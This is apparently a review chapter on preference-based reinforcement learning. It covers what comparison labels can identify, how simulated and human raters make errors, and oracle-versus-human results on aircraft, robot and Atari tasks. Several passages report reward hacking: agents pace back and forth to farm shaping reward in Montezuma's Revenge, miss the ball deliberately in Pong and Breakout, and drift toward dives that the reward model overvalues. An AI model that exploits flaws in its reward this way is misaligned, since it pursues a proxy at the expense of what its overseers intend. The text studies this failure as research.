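Labels from a rater who always chose the better flight would reveal only the order of the flights, but the guarantees above depend on knowing how much better one flight is than another. If a pilot always ranks excellent landings above decent ones and decent ones above poor ones, the three could be worth 10, 1 and 0, or 10, 9 and 0. When the steep approach has an even chance of an excellent or a poor landing, it is worth 5. That is better than an approach that always ends in a decent landing in the first case, and worse in the second. No further comparison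 of single landings can show which case is true.

A rater whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model does reveal how much better one flight is than another, because she errs more often when the two are close in value. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what unlimited labels can determine. With Bradley-Terry noise, comparisons of clips determine the reward of every possible step, including its absolute level, because the paper allows clips of different lengths. Comparisons of complete trajectories determine less. For instance, they can't distinguish a reward function from one that also adds reward for losing altitude early and subtracts it later. Such changes add the same amount to every trajectory, so they don't affect which policy is best.

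Comparisons without noise can narrow down the rewards much less than noisy ones. In some environments, the order of all the clips is enough to determine the rewards up to a common scale, since a pilot who prefers two decent seconds to one excellent and one poor second reveals something about how far apart the rewards are. In others, almost any stretching of the rewards that preserves the order fits equally well. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most of the data sources they studied are enough to find an optimal policy, but that noiseless comparisons are not when outcomes are partly random. They stress that the advantage of noisy labels depends on the precise form of the noise.

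If the agent's actions fully determined the outcome, an order could be enough, because the agent could aim for the highest-ranked flight available from each starting position. Even then it would have to recognise its situation. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, studied this problem in language models, which have to apply a limited set of skills to a vast number of questions that they cannot fully tell apart. An example of theirs carries over to a jet that must use one landing technique in three kinds of wind because it can't sense which one is blowing:

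| Technique | Wind 1 | Wind 2 | Wind 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

C has the highest total, although it is never the best in any wind. If C were worth 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 instead, the rater would rank the techniques the same way in each wind, but C's total would be 1.1 and A would be the right choice. The usual training method in effect gives each technique two points for every first place and one for every second, so it picks A in both cases.

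Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any way of learning from error-free comparisons, there is some set of true values for which the result falls short of the best achievable by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of skills. This holds even with unlimited labels. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, that no algorithm using only such labels can always select the most preferred model. Both are worst-case results, so they rule out a general guarantee, but an algorithm may still do well on a particular task.

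One remedy, in principle, is to ask raters about gambles directly. A pilot could compare a guaranteed decent landing with a 40% chance of an excellent one and a 60% chance of a poor one. If she is indifferent when the chance of an excellent landing is one third, she values a decent landing a third of the way from a poor one to an excellent one. Skalse and colleagues show that consistent preferences between such gambles determine the reward well enough to find the best policy. But comparing gambles requires the pilot to weigh risks, which is a different skill from recognising a well-flown approach.

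### Rewards outside the assumed class

The proofs also require the true reward function to be one the algorithm can represent. If pilots care about how abruptly the stick moves, but the features record only the jet's position and speed, no choice of weights can express their preferences. The procedure will still return a reward model, but the theorem does not apply to it.

A rater's judgement may not be a sum of rewards for single steps. An instructor might judge a flight by its worst moment, and then no assignment of points to single steps reproduces her judgement. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, avoid this problem by letting the reward depend on the whole trajectory. Their rater scores each attempt on a fixed scale instead of comparing two. They prove that average regret falls towards zero with more attempts,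 but they assume that the scores follow a particular probability model and that the algorithm already knows how the environment responds to every action. The constants in their bound are also so large that they left them out in their experiments.

Wang and colleagues go further and drop the reward function. They prove that an algorithm can find an approximate von Neumann winner without assuming a noise curve, even when preferences form cycles. But the algorithm then optimizes the share of comparisons won instead of the return. In the landing example, suppose the shallow approach always gives a decent landing, worth 1, while the steep approach has a 40% chance of an excellent landing, worth 3, and otherwise gives one worth 0. A consistent rater prefers the shallow approach in 60% of pairs, so it wins even though the steep approach has the higher expected return (1.2 against 1).

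### An accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy

The remaining assumption is about which flights the rater sees. A reward model can be accurate on average but badly wrong about one important kind of behaviour. Suppose 99% of the labelled flights are ordinary approaches, which the model scores perfectly, and 1% end with a dive at the runway. The dives have a true return of −60, but the model gives them −30, so its average error is only 0.3 points. If the best ordinary approach returns −40, the agent will learn to dive every time, and its regret will be 20 points.

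The $2b$ argument shows what went wrong. It needs the model to be accurate on the flights of the best policy and on those of the learned policy, whereas the 0.3 points are an average over the labelled flights. Suppose that neither policy produces any kind of flight more than $C$ times as often as the labelled data contain it. An average error of $\eta$ on the data can then grow to at most $C\eta$ on either policy, so

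$$\text{regret} \le 2C\eta$$

Dives are 100 times as common under the diving policy as in the data, so the policy's average error can reach 100 × 0.3, or 30 points, and here it does. Halving the model's average error would halve the bound, as would doubling the share of dives among the labelled flights at the same average error. If the data contain no dives, $C$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

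Training makes this worse than chance alone would, because it steers the agent toward whatever the model overvalues (see "What happens when a policy is trained hard against imperfect ratings?"). REGIME addresses this by choosing varied flights before anyone labels them. Methods that learn from a fixed collection of labels must assume the collection is already varied enough, which Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note can be hard to achieve in practice.

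Coverage is even harder to achieve when an agent trains in one environment and works in another. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward in the new states depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. For example, pilots' labels of simulated approaches can't determine how the reward model will score an approach through a gust that the simulator never produces, however skilled the pilots are.

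## How close to optimal does training get when an oracle gives the labels?

When an oracle labels every pair correctly, an agent can do almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Bewley and colleagues showed this in their aircraft study, where they measured regret on three tasks. Labeling errors lower performance by an amount that depends on which pairs they affect as well as how many.

### Three flying tasks

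Besides landing, Bewley and colleagues set the agent two tasks that involve a second jet. In Follow, the other jet flies straight in the opposite direction to the agent, which has to turn round, join the other jet's path and stay on it. In Chase, the other jet manoeuvres at random, and the agent has to keep it in sight at a steady distance without dropping below a safe altitude. Flights in both tasks last about 20 seconds.

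The oracle for Chase uses this reward for each step:

$$r = -\left(|d - 20| + 10\,\ell + 5\,|\varphi| + 100\cdot[\text{altitude} < 50]\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the other jet, $\ell$ is the angle between the agent's nose and the other jet, and $\varphi$ is the agent's roll angle. The square bracket equals 1 when the altitude is below 50 and 0 otherwise. An agent that flies level at a safe altitude, with the other jet directly ahead at a distance of 45, scores −25, or −125 if its altitude is below 50. The Follow oracle is simpler and mainly penalises distance from the other jet and any difference between the two jets' upward directions.

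In the main experiments, the oracle always preferred the flight with the higher return. Each training run had 200 flights and 1,000 comparisons, so the oracle compared each new flight with about five earlier ones.

The agent chose its actions with a planning algorithm called PETS. Before any labelling, five neural networks were trained on 100,000 steps of random flying, or about 28 hours of simulated time, to predict how the jet responds to its controls. At each step of a flight, the agent used their predictions to search for the ten-step sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward. It took the first action in that sequence, then searched again. The agent therefore needed the labels only to learn what to aim for, which helps explain why 200 flights, little more than an hour of flying, were enough.

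### Reward trees

Bewley and colleagues wanted a reward model that people could read, and compared neural networks with *reward trees*. A reward tree scores each step of a flight using a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the altitude is below 50. The answers lead to a "leaf", which holds the reward for that step. The finished trees had around 20 leaves, few enough for a person to inspect the whole model.

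The computer starts by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons, which gives an estimated return for each flight. It then spreads each return evenly over the flight's steps, and sets the reward of a leaf to the average over all the steps that fall in it. Suppose a good flight has an estimated return of −20 and a bad one −60, and both last 20 steps. Their steps are worth −1 and −3 each. A leaf that contains six steps from the good flight and two from the bad one gets a reward of

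$$\frac{6 \times (-1) + 2 \times (-3)}{8} = -1.5$$

The computer grows the tree by repeatedly adding the question that most reduces the number of labels it predicts wrongly. It then removes questions that improve the predictions too little to justify a larger tree. An older version of the method chose questions that made the estimated returns within each leaf as similar as possible.

The table gives the median oracle regret ratio over ten runs, with the best run in brackets. A ratio of 0 means the policy matches the reference agent, and 1 means it does no better than random.

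| Task | Neural network | Reward tree | Reward tree, older version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

In the typical run, agents with neural-network reward models lost at most 1.4% of the gap between random flying and the reference agent, while agents with the newer trees lost 4% to 12%. The trees came closest to the networks on Land, which has the most complicated oracle. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the difference may shrink as the true reward becomes more complex, but say this needs further experiments.

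The best Chase tree had 17 leaves and had learned the altitude limit correctly. It had not learned that the ideal distance is 20, since the smallest distance in any of the questions used to train it was 43.3. The agent using this tree still did slightly better than the reference agent, possibly because the tree also penalised it for falling further behind. The oracle's formula does not do this directly, and the penalty may help an agent that plans only ten steps ahead.

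A good average return can also hide rare failures. The agent trained on this tree dropped below the safe altitude in eight of 500 flights (1.6%). In a simulator that lowers the score somewhat, but an air force would want to know about it however high the average was.

Bewley and colleagues wrote the oracles only to measure performance, and they call them an "artificial construct". They hold that good handling has no unambiguous model, so a regret ratio near zero shows that their method can recover a formula but doesn't show that it can recover a pilot's judgement. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account of the same experiments, describes a plan to test the method with real human preferences, but the 2023 version still left studies with real experts to future work.

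### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

The simulated teachers that Lee and colleagues built for B-Pref show what happens when the labels are less than perfect. Unless a teacher skips a pair or calls it a tie, it prefers the first clip with probability

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,(r^1_t - r^2_t)\right)}$$

and then reverses its answer with probability $\epsilon$. Here $r^1_t$ and $r^2_t$ are the true rewards at step $t$ of the two clips, which are both $H$ steps long. The setting $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature described earlier, so a larger value means fewer mistakes.

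A value of $\gamma$ below 1 makes the teacher short-sighted, meaning it gives more weight to later steps in a clip. Lee and colleagues used 0.9. In a 50-step clip, that gives the first step only 0.6% of the last step's weight, and the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total.

Lee and colleagues set the thresholds for skips and ties at 10% of what the agent's current policy would score on average in a clip of the same length. If the policy averages 25 points per clip, the teacher skips pairs in which both clips score below 2.5, and calls two clips equal if their scores differ by less than 2.5.

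Lee and colleagues changed one of these settings at a time and trained agents on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. They allowed up to 2,000 labels for the walking tasks and 20,000 for the arm tasks. Skips and ties did little harm. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, they led to better results than a teacher that always picked a winner. A forced choice between two nearly identical clips probably teaches the reward model very little.

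Wrong labels reduced performance much more. Performance was often poor when the teacher reversed 10% of its answers, or when it followed the formula with $\beta = 1$, which made it err mostly on close pairs. One common remedy, used by Christiano and colleagues, is to train the reward model on the assumption that 10% of answers are random, but it barely helped when Lee and colleagues tried it on a walking robot.

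The aircraft agents were more tolerant of labelling errors. In further experiments, Bewley and colleagues found that the oracle's error rate could rise to about 20% before performance fell markedly. The agents also performed well when the oracle gave more weight to the end of a flight. The researchers produced the labelling errors by raising the temperature in the Bradley-Terry model, so the errors were random. At a temperature of 10, an oracle mislabels 45% of pairs whose returns differ by 2 points, but only 0.7% of pairs that differ by 50. Confusing two almost equal flights does little harm, whereas preferring a crash to a landing could do a great deal.

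The aircraft tasks also seem to need few labels, since agents trained on 250 comparisons instead of the usual 1,000 showed no major drop in performance. By the rule for random flips in the previous section, 1,000 labels with a 20% flip rate are roughly as informative as 360 correct ones, which is still more than 250. The rule is only approximate here because the oracle's errors were not spread evenly over the pairs, but it suggests that the agents tolerated those errors partly by having more labels than they needed.

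Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the cost of random errors on three simulated robots. They allowed 1,000 labels for Walker and HalfCheetah, which have two legs each, and 4,000 for the four-legged Quadruped. The table gives the average return over five runs, out of a possible 1,000:

| Labels reversed at random | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
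|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 848 | 652 | 575 |
| 20% | 633 | 555 | 328 |
| 30% | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| 40% | 120 | 309 | 102 |

Performance falls steadily on all three, even though the agents used RIME, an algorithm designed to find and correct wrong labels. The results show no sign of a general threshold below which errors are harmless. They also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 270 for Quadruped at the lowest error rate.

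### Mistakes that depend on the behaviour

Raters make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. They are more likely to confuse two flights that look alike, or to miss a detail that is hard to see. Li and colleagues call this *feature-dependent noise* and model it by making the probability of a wrong label depend on the two clips. They then reversed the same share of labels as in the table above, but varied how they chose which ones.

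One simulated teacher made its mistakes on pairs of similar clips. Another tended to err when the two clips differed in how much force the robot's joints applied, on the theory that violent movements look unstable and mislead the rater. A third mislabelled the pairs for which the reward model predicted nearly equal returns. Li and colleagues also combined these rules and built an adversarial teacher whose mistakes were designed to exploit RIME's weaknesses.

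Which pairs are mislabeled could matter more than how many. With 40% of labels wrong, HalfCheetah agents averaged a return of 309 when the errors were random, but only 2 when they fell on the pairs the reward model was least certain about. When the teacher used both uncertainty and similarity to choose which pairs to mislabel, the return was practically zero. But Walker agents did better when the errors fell on similar clips, with a return of 360 compared with 120 for random errors. Li and colleagues explain that similar clips usually have similar rewards, so mixing them up does less damage.

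RIME's method of finding errors helps explain the worst results. It flags a label as suspect when the label strongly contradicts the reward model's prediction. If the model has no firm prediction for a pair, a wrong label does not strongly contradict it, so RIME misses the error and the model learns from it.

Across the three robots and eight kinds of feature-dependent noise, agents did worse than with random errors in 83% of comparisons at an error rate of 10%, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. If the type of error made no difference, about half of the comparisons would go each way, so these results suggest that feature-dependent noise does more harm, though not consistently. Many of the individual differences are also small compared with the variation between runs.

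Some of these teachers probably mislead the reward model more than real people would. A person who can't tell two clips apart will guess and be right about half the time, but the uncertainty-based teacher mislabels all of its selected pairs, which gives the reward model consistent evidence for the wrong answer. Li and colleagues leave user studies of how often people make such errors to future work.

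When an AI model labelled the images, its mistakes were milder than random ones. In a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL mislabelled about 46% of pairs, mostly those in which the pole stood at nearly the same angle. The agent still reached a return of −201, while an agent trained with random errors at the same rate reached only −2,237. In a harder task with a robot arm and a football, the model's errors also fell mostly on similar images, but no version of it gave labels good enough for the agent to solve the task.

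An error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a rater can train an agent. Two pilots might both disagree with the true reward on 20% of pairs, one because she can't separate similar approaches and the other because he misjudges every approach in a crosswind. The 20% tolerance in the aircraft study is some evidence that the first pilot could train an agent well, but very little evidence that the second could.

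### Other recent results

When an oracle gives the labels, agents trained on preferences can match or exceed agents trained on the true reward on standard benchmarks. Christiano and colleagues came close to this on simulated robots in 2017 (see "What happens when people replace the oracle on tasks that can still be scored?"). More recent work also tests agents that learn from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, without practising in the environment.

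*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results with oracle labels for simulated robots that hop or walk. On the benchmark's scale, random behaviour scores 0 and an agent fully trained on the true reward scores 100. Using recordings that included expert behaviour, the method scored 106 on a hopping task and 108 on a walking task, for regret ratios of about −0.06 and −0.08. When the walking recordings came from an agent that was still learning, the score fell to 66, for a regret ratio of 0.34. The oracle was equally accurate in both cases, but the agent had fewer examples of good behaviour to learn from.

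*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) trains a single neural network on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. On a task where a simulated robot hand has to reach a target, the method learned only from oracle preferences, yet it did better than a competing method that learned from the true rewards. The result surprised the researchers. The competing method may simply have used the rewards less efficiently than the new method used the labels.

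Other methods remain far from optimal. *PAWS* (2026) tested DPPO, an older algorithm that trains the policy directly on preferences without a reward model, on ten robot-arm tasks. A shortage of labels was evidently not the main problem, since success rates ranged from 1% to 29% with 50 labels and from 1% to 35% with 500. On the button-pressing task, the success rate was 15% in both cases.

### What an oracle hides

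In most of these experiments, researchers chose a true reward that the reward model could learn. Bewley and colleagues gave their models 30 measurements of each step, such as speed, altitude and g-force, chosen with the help of aerospace engineers. Every term in the three oracles is computed from these measurements, so the models had all the information they needed. A pilot might also care about the wind or what happens after touchdown, which the measurements don't cover. The oracles also judged each flight by a sum of rewards for single steps, as the fitting procedure assumes.

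Lee and colleagues made similar choices to isolate the problem of learning from preferences. Their agents observed the robots' own measurements instead of camera images, and the true reward gave useful feedback at every step. They suggested images and sparser rewards as future work.

A known reward function also makes it easier to choose an algorithm's settings. Lee and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately for each task. If pilots gave the labels, each candidate setting could need a new round of labels, and someone would have to judge the resulting agents. Picking the best of several runs would be just as difficult. The best of ten neural-network runs on Land had a regret ratio of −0.030, against a median of 0.014, but researchers could identify it only because the oracle's reward function scored every run.

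An oracle can also supply as many labels as an algorithm needs. Li and colleagues allowed up to 80,000 labels for a task in which a robot arm uses a hammer. A person working at the pace of the contractors in the 2017 experiments, three to five seconds per pair, would need between 67 and 111 hours to label that many pairs for one training run. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) notes that comparing pairs requires a person to assess twice as many clips as giving the same number of individual ratings.

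A person's standards may change over that many hours. A pilot who has watched several hundred steadily improving approaches may start to penalise faults she ignored at first. Lee and colleagues' simulated teachers reproduce a small part of this, because their thresholds for skips and ties rise as the agent improves, but the reward function behind their choices stays the same throughout.

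## What happens when people replace the oracle on tasks that can still be scored?

When people replace the oracle, agents usually do slightly worse, but on some tasks they do better and on a few they fail. Researchers can measure the difference on benchmark tasks by scoring the policies with the known reward function.

Christiano and colleagues made this comparison in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, returned to Atari with agents that also learned from recordings of a skilled player. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, asked an online crowd to teach a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. Most recently, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based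 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose oracle results appear in the previous section, repeated most of its tests with human labels. Most of the raters were not experts:

| Comparison | Who gave the labels | Human labels per task | Runs with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 simulated robots, 2017 | Contractors; one of the researchers for two robots | 700 | 1 |
| 7 Atari games, 2017 | Contractors | 5,500 | 1 |
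| 9 Atari games, 2018 | Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning | up to 6,800 | 1 |
| Stand, walk and run, 2024 | 2,033 anonymous crowd workers, 50 per pair | 1,000 | 10 |
| 7 sets of recorded behaviour, 2026 | Four people from outside robotics; labels from an earlier project for three sets | 10 | 5 |

### How much is a human label worth?

For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle labels. Agents with 700 oracle labels nearly matched those trained on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as oracle labels to equally efficient, so in the worst case 700 human labels were as useful as about 350 oracle labels. By the earlier rule for random flips, flipping about 15% of correct labels would also halve their efficiency.

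On the Atari games, agents with 5,500 human labels usually did as well as, or slightly worse than, agents with the same number of oracle labels. Often they did about as well as agents with 3,300 oracle labels, which is the shortfall expected if about 11% of the human labels were flipped. Ibarz and colleagues later found that their own contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. At those rates, a human label is worth 64% to 81% as much as a correct one, so random mistakes could explain much of the shortfall.

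Christiano and colleagues suggest two further causes. Several contractors labelled the same run and may have applied different standards. They also worked at uneven rates, so their labels could cluster in a narrow stretch of the agent's experience. Labels from pilots who work on them between flights would cluster in the same way.

These estimates are rough because each human result comes from a single run, while the oracle curves average five runs for the robots and three for the games. Results in reinforcement learning can vary widely between runs. A single run can show that human labels are good enough to train a robot, but it can't reliably show whether a human label is worth half as much as an oracle label or just as much.

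The agent trained on human labels did badly at one Atari game, Qbert, in which a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. The agent never learned to finish the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were confusing, and Ibarz and colleagues found some support for this. Over clips of 1.7 seconds, their human-trained reward model missed fine distinctions, such as whether the character had covered one block or two. Over longer stretches, the model tracked the game's score well. Their agent, which also learned from recordings of a skilled player, did about as well with human labels as with an oracle's.

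Newer methods need far fewer labels from people. The 2026 method starts with ten labelled pairs of clips from a collection of recorded behaviour. A neural network trained on videos of everyday human activity converts each clip into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar movements. A calculation called optimal transport then matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones so that the total distance between matched clips is as small as possible. If one clip in a new pair mostly matches clips the rater preferred, and the other mostly matches clips she rejected, the computer labels the first as better. It labels 10,000 pairs this way for the walking and hopping robots and 50,000 for a robot arm, and keeps only the labels with a high enough matching score.

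The table compares results using scripted labels (from an oracle) with results using human labels. The last column shows a policy that imitates the recordings and uses no labels. The first three rows use the benchmark scale from the previous section, on which an agent fully trained on the true reward scores 100. The other rows show success rates in per cent.

| Task | Scripted labels | Human labels | Imitation |
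|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, with expert recordings | 105.7 | 109.3 | 55.1 |
| Walking, with a learner's recordings | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.2 |
| Walking, with expert recordings | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.4 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 57.5 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.5 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 39.1 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 49.3 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.6 |

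On six of the seven tasks, the difference between human and scripted labels is within the variation between runs. The walking task with expert recordings accounts for more than three quarters of the difference between the two averages. Without it, the averages would be 73.7 and 72.9.

On that task, the human-trained policy did worse than imitation. Even a policy trained with a reward of zero at every step scored 100.7, so the human labels apparently did more harm than good. The published results don't explain why. With only ten labels, one unusual judgement makes up a tenth of the evidence, and the computer can copy it to thousands of other pairs.

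The same method worked on a real robot arm. After training with five comparisons from a person, it lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts. Imitation succeeded in two, and a reward model trained on the five labels alone succeeded in five. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and this test had no oracle for comparison.

Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the number of labels in another way. Before collecting any comparisons, they let the agent move at random and trained the reward model to give all of that behaviour the lowest possible reward. Sixteen people, 12 with a background in AI, then labelled clips from one or both of two simple tasks. They gave 40 labels per person for swinging a pendulum upright and 48 for doing the same with a pole on a cart. With human labels, the method significantly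 outperformed PEBBLE on both tasks, either at the end of training or over the whole of it. On the cart task, it performed about as well with people as with a simulated teacher. Muslimani and Taylor chose these tasks because agents can solve them with few labels, so the result may not extend to harder ones.

### When people do better than the oracle

Training on human labels sometimes produces a better policy than training on oracle labels, even when measured by the oracle's own reward function. This happened in the racing game Enduro, where players earn points by overtaking other cars. An agent that steers at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it seldom receives a reward to learn from. Christiano and colleagues report that people tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, so the agent could learn from their labels before its first successful pass. The agent trained on human labels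 beat one trained directly on the game's score with the same kind of learning algorithm.

Researchers call this *reward shaping*, which means adding intermediate rewards that lead the agent towards a goal it has not yet reached. An oracle doesn't do this unless someone has written such rewards into its formula. Otherwise, if neither clip earns a point, the oracle scores the pair as a tie, even if the car was about to overtake in one clip and had driven off the road in the other.

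Shaping also seems to explain why human labels did better on Ant, a four-legged robot. The researchers told raters to put an upright posture first and speed second. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less than this instruction. The result therefore reflects the researchers' instruction as much as the raters' judgement.

Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels had an advantage in only one of nine games, the space shooter Beamrider, and again suspected that shaping was the reason. In the 2026 experiments, scripted labels did not work for one set of hopping recordings, even in large numbers and with several algorithms. With human labels, an agent scored 91.1, slightly above the 87.5 of an agent trained on the true reward.

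### Reward pits

Shaping can also teach the agent the wrong thing. Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels did clearly worse than oracle labels in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Their agents began by imitating an expert game tester, then learned from that person's recordings and up to 6,800 labels during 50 million steps of play. At their assumed pace of 750 labels an hour, a person would need about nine hours to provide all 6,800.

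In Pong and Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. The raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the learned reward sometimes made missing the ball worthwhile, because play restarted with an easy hit.

The short clips may have encouraged this. Many 1.7-second clips contain no point, so the oracle scores a pair of them as a tie, but a person who sees a hit in only one of them will clearly prefer that one. The instructions may have contributed too. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues gave their Breakout raters a list of good behaviour that put hitting the ball first, then breaking blocks, and the raters in 2018 may have been following similar instructions.

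In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer has to cross dangerous rooms to collect keys and treasure. Raters penalised deaths, which do not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

Ibarz and colleagues tested how much of the damage came from random mistakes by giving an oracle various error rates. Error rates of 5% to 10%, the range they observed in people, made little difference in most games but seriously reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where the raters' dislike of deaths also played a part. Random errors explain less of the damage in Pong and Breakout, where the main problem seems to be that raters consistently valued something other than the score.

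In games that require a lot of exploration, the raters' labels created what Ibarz and colleagues call *reward pits*, situations in which the agent keeps collecting learned reward by repeating something useless. The researchers had thought people might be most useful in these games because they could reward promising directions, and the raters did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions.

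Suppose a key lies at the top of a ladder ten steps away. Raters prefer clips in which the explorer walks towards the ladder, so the reward model learns to give 1 point for each step towards it and 0 for each step away. The key is worth 20 points, and nothing else in the game earns any. Walking straight to the key earns 10 + 20, or 30 points. Pacing back and forth earns 1 point every two steps, or 50 points over 100 steps, so the agent learns to pace.

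Each short clip of the approach still looks like progress to a rater who can't see that the explorer has just walked away. Christiano and colleagues told raters to ignore how the agent got into its situation, and Ibarz and colleagues likewise asked theirs to judge only what was visible in the clip. If raters penalised a step away as heavily as they rewarded a step forward, pacing would earn no net reward and the agent would go for the key. But they would have to do this consistently across thousands of pairs, few of which show the two movements side by side.

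Raters who keep labelling during training can sometimes correct such behaviour once they see it. The section "What happens when a policy is trained hard against imperfect ratings?" covers what happens when the labels stop. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that demonstrations guide exploration more consistently than shaping by raters does. Even with oracle labels, their agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations. Pilots can demonstrate a landing, so an aircraft agent would not have to learn how to reach the runway from comparisons alone.

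### The gap near the target

The last part of training matters most for near-optimality, and Metcalf and colleagues found that human labels fell behind there. They trained the two-legged robot with ten rounds of labels. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs, and the majority answer became the label. Each training run used 100 of those pairs per round, or 1,000 in all. The last round came at step 190,000, and the agent then trained for another 310,000 steps without new labels.

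The table gives their normalised returns for three stages, averaged over ten runs. The reference agent is always at the same point in training:

| Stage and source of labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round, human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After the first round, oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Up to the last round, human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to the last round, oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
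| After the last round, human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round, oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The first round is the cleanest comparison, because people and the oracle labelled the same pairs. The human labels produced better policies on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that ties explain this result. At this stage the robot mostly flailed, and people often called two clips equal, whereas the oracle always picked a winner, however small the difference. Lee and colleagues also found that ties can help. In the running task, the agent trained on the true reward had also barely begun to learn, so figures near 1 don't mean that the robot ran well.

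The crowd and the oracle gave the same label to 75% of these first pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. The human-trained agent still matched the oracle-trained one at running, despite the low agreement. Many of the mismatches must have been ties, which give the reward model little information but don't train it toward the wrong preference.

Agents trained on human labels and agents trained on oracle labels did equally well for most of the labelling period. Their performance differed only after the last round, and the gap was widest in standing, which is usually the easiest of the three tasks to learn. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people are less able to guide a policy as it gets closer to the target behaviour. Two clips of a robot standing fairly well may look the same to a viewer, while the oracle can still detect a small difference in reward.

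If that were the whole explanation, raters should have disagreed more as the robot improved, and they disagreed less. Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same answer about a clip pair, and $\bar P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 0 if raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If 40% agreement were expected by chance, observed agreement would have risen from 46% to 67%. The increase came mainly from more raters preferring the same clip, rather than from more of them calling the clips equal. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that choosing became easier, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that it became harder.

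Random mistakes by individuals are also unlikely to be the cause, because majority voting removes most of them. If each of 50 people independently picked the better clip 70% of the time, the majority would be right in more than 99% of pairs.

Another possibility is that the crowd and the benchmark used different definitions of walking and running. The agent that people taught to "walk" runs, with both feet off the ground at once. Metcalf and colleagues took their walking instructions from Christiano and colleagues, who had told raters to look first at how far the robot moved to the right and then at how high its centre was. Someone following those instructions would prefer a run to a walk. The agent taught to "run" may be walking, though this isn't clear from the video.

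Standing fits this explanation best. In the later rounds, raters largely agreed with one another on most of the standing pairs, yet the crowd matched the oracle less often on standing than on the other tasks. This would happen if the raters shared an idea of good standing that differed from the oracle's. For example, they might prefer a robot that keeps still to one that stands taller but sways, even if the benchmark gives more points for height. Such a difference would matter little until the robot could stand.

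The walking results give some support to the original conclusion, since the crowd matched the oracle less often in the last two rounds, but on the other two tasks agreement rose slightly in those rounds. In the 2026 results with expert recordings, human labels did much worse than scripted ones on walking but slightly better on hopping.

The end of labelling may also have contributed to the gap, which opened when the labels stopped and the reward model had to score behaviour that no rater had seen. Metcalf and colleagues note that the human-trained reward models generalised less well to such behaviour. The oracle-trained models also had to score unseen behaviour, so the lack of new labels can't be the only cause, but people might have narrowed the gap if they had kept labelling.

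Metcalf and colleagues scored the agents only with the benchmark's reward function, so a return of 0.61 for standing could mean either that the raters failed to teach the robot what people want or that the benchmark penalised it for doing what they asked. A fresh group of raters could separate these explanations by comparing the finished agents. The first would be right if they preferred the oracle-trained robot, and the second if they preferred the human-trained one. For standing, the better explanation seems to be that the original raters shared an idea of the task that differed from the benchmark's, but the experiment does not establish this.

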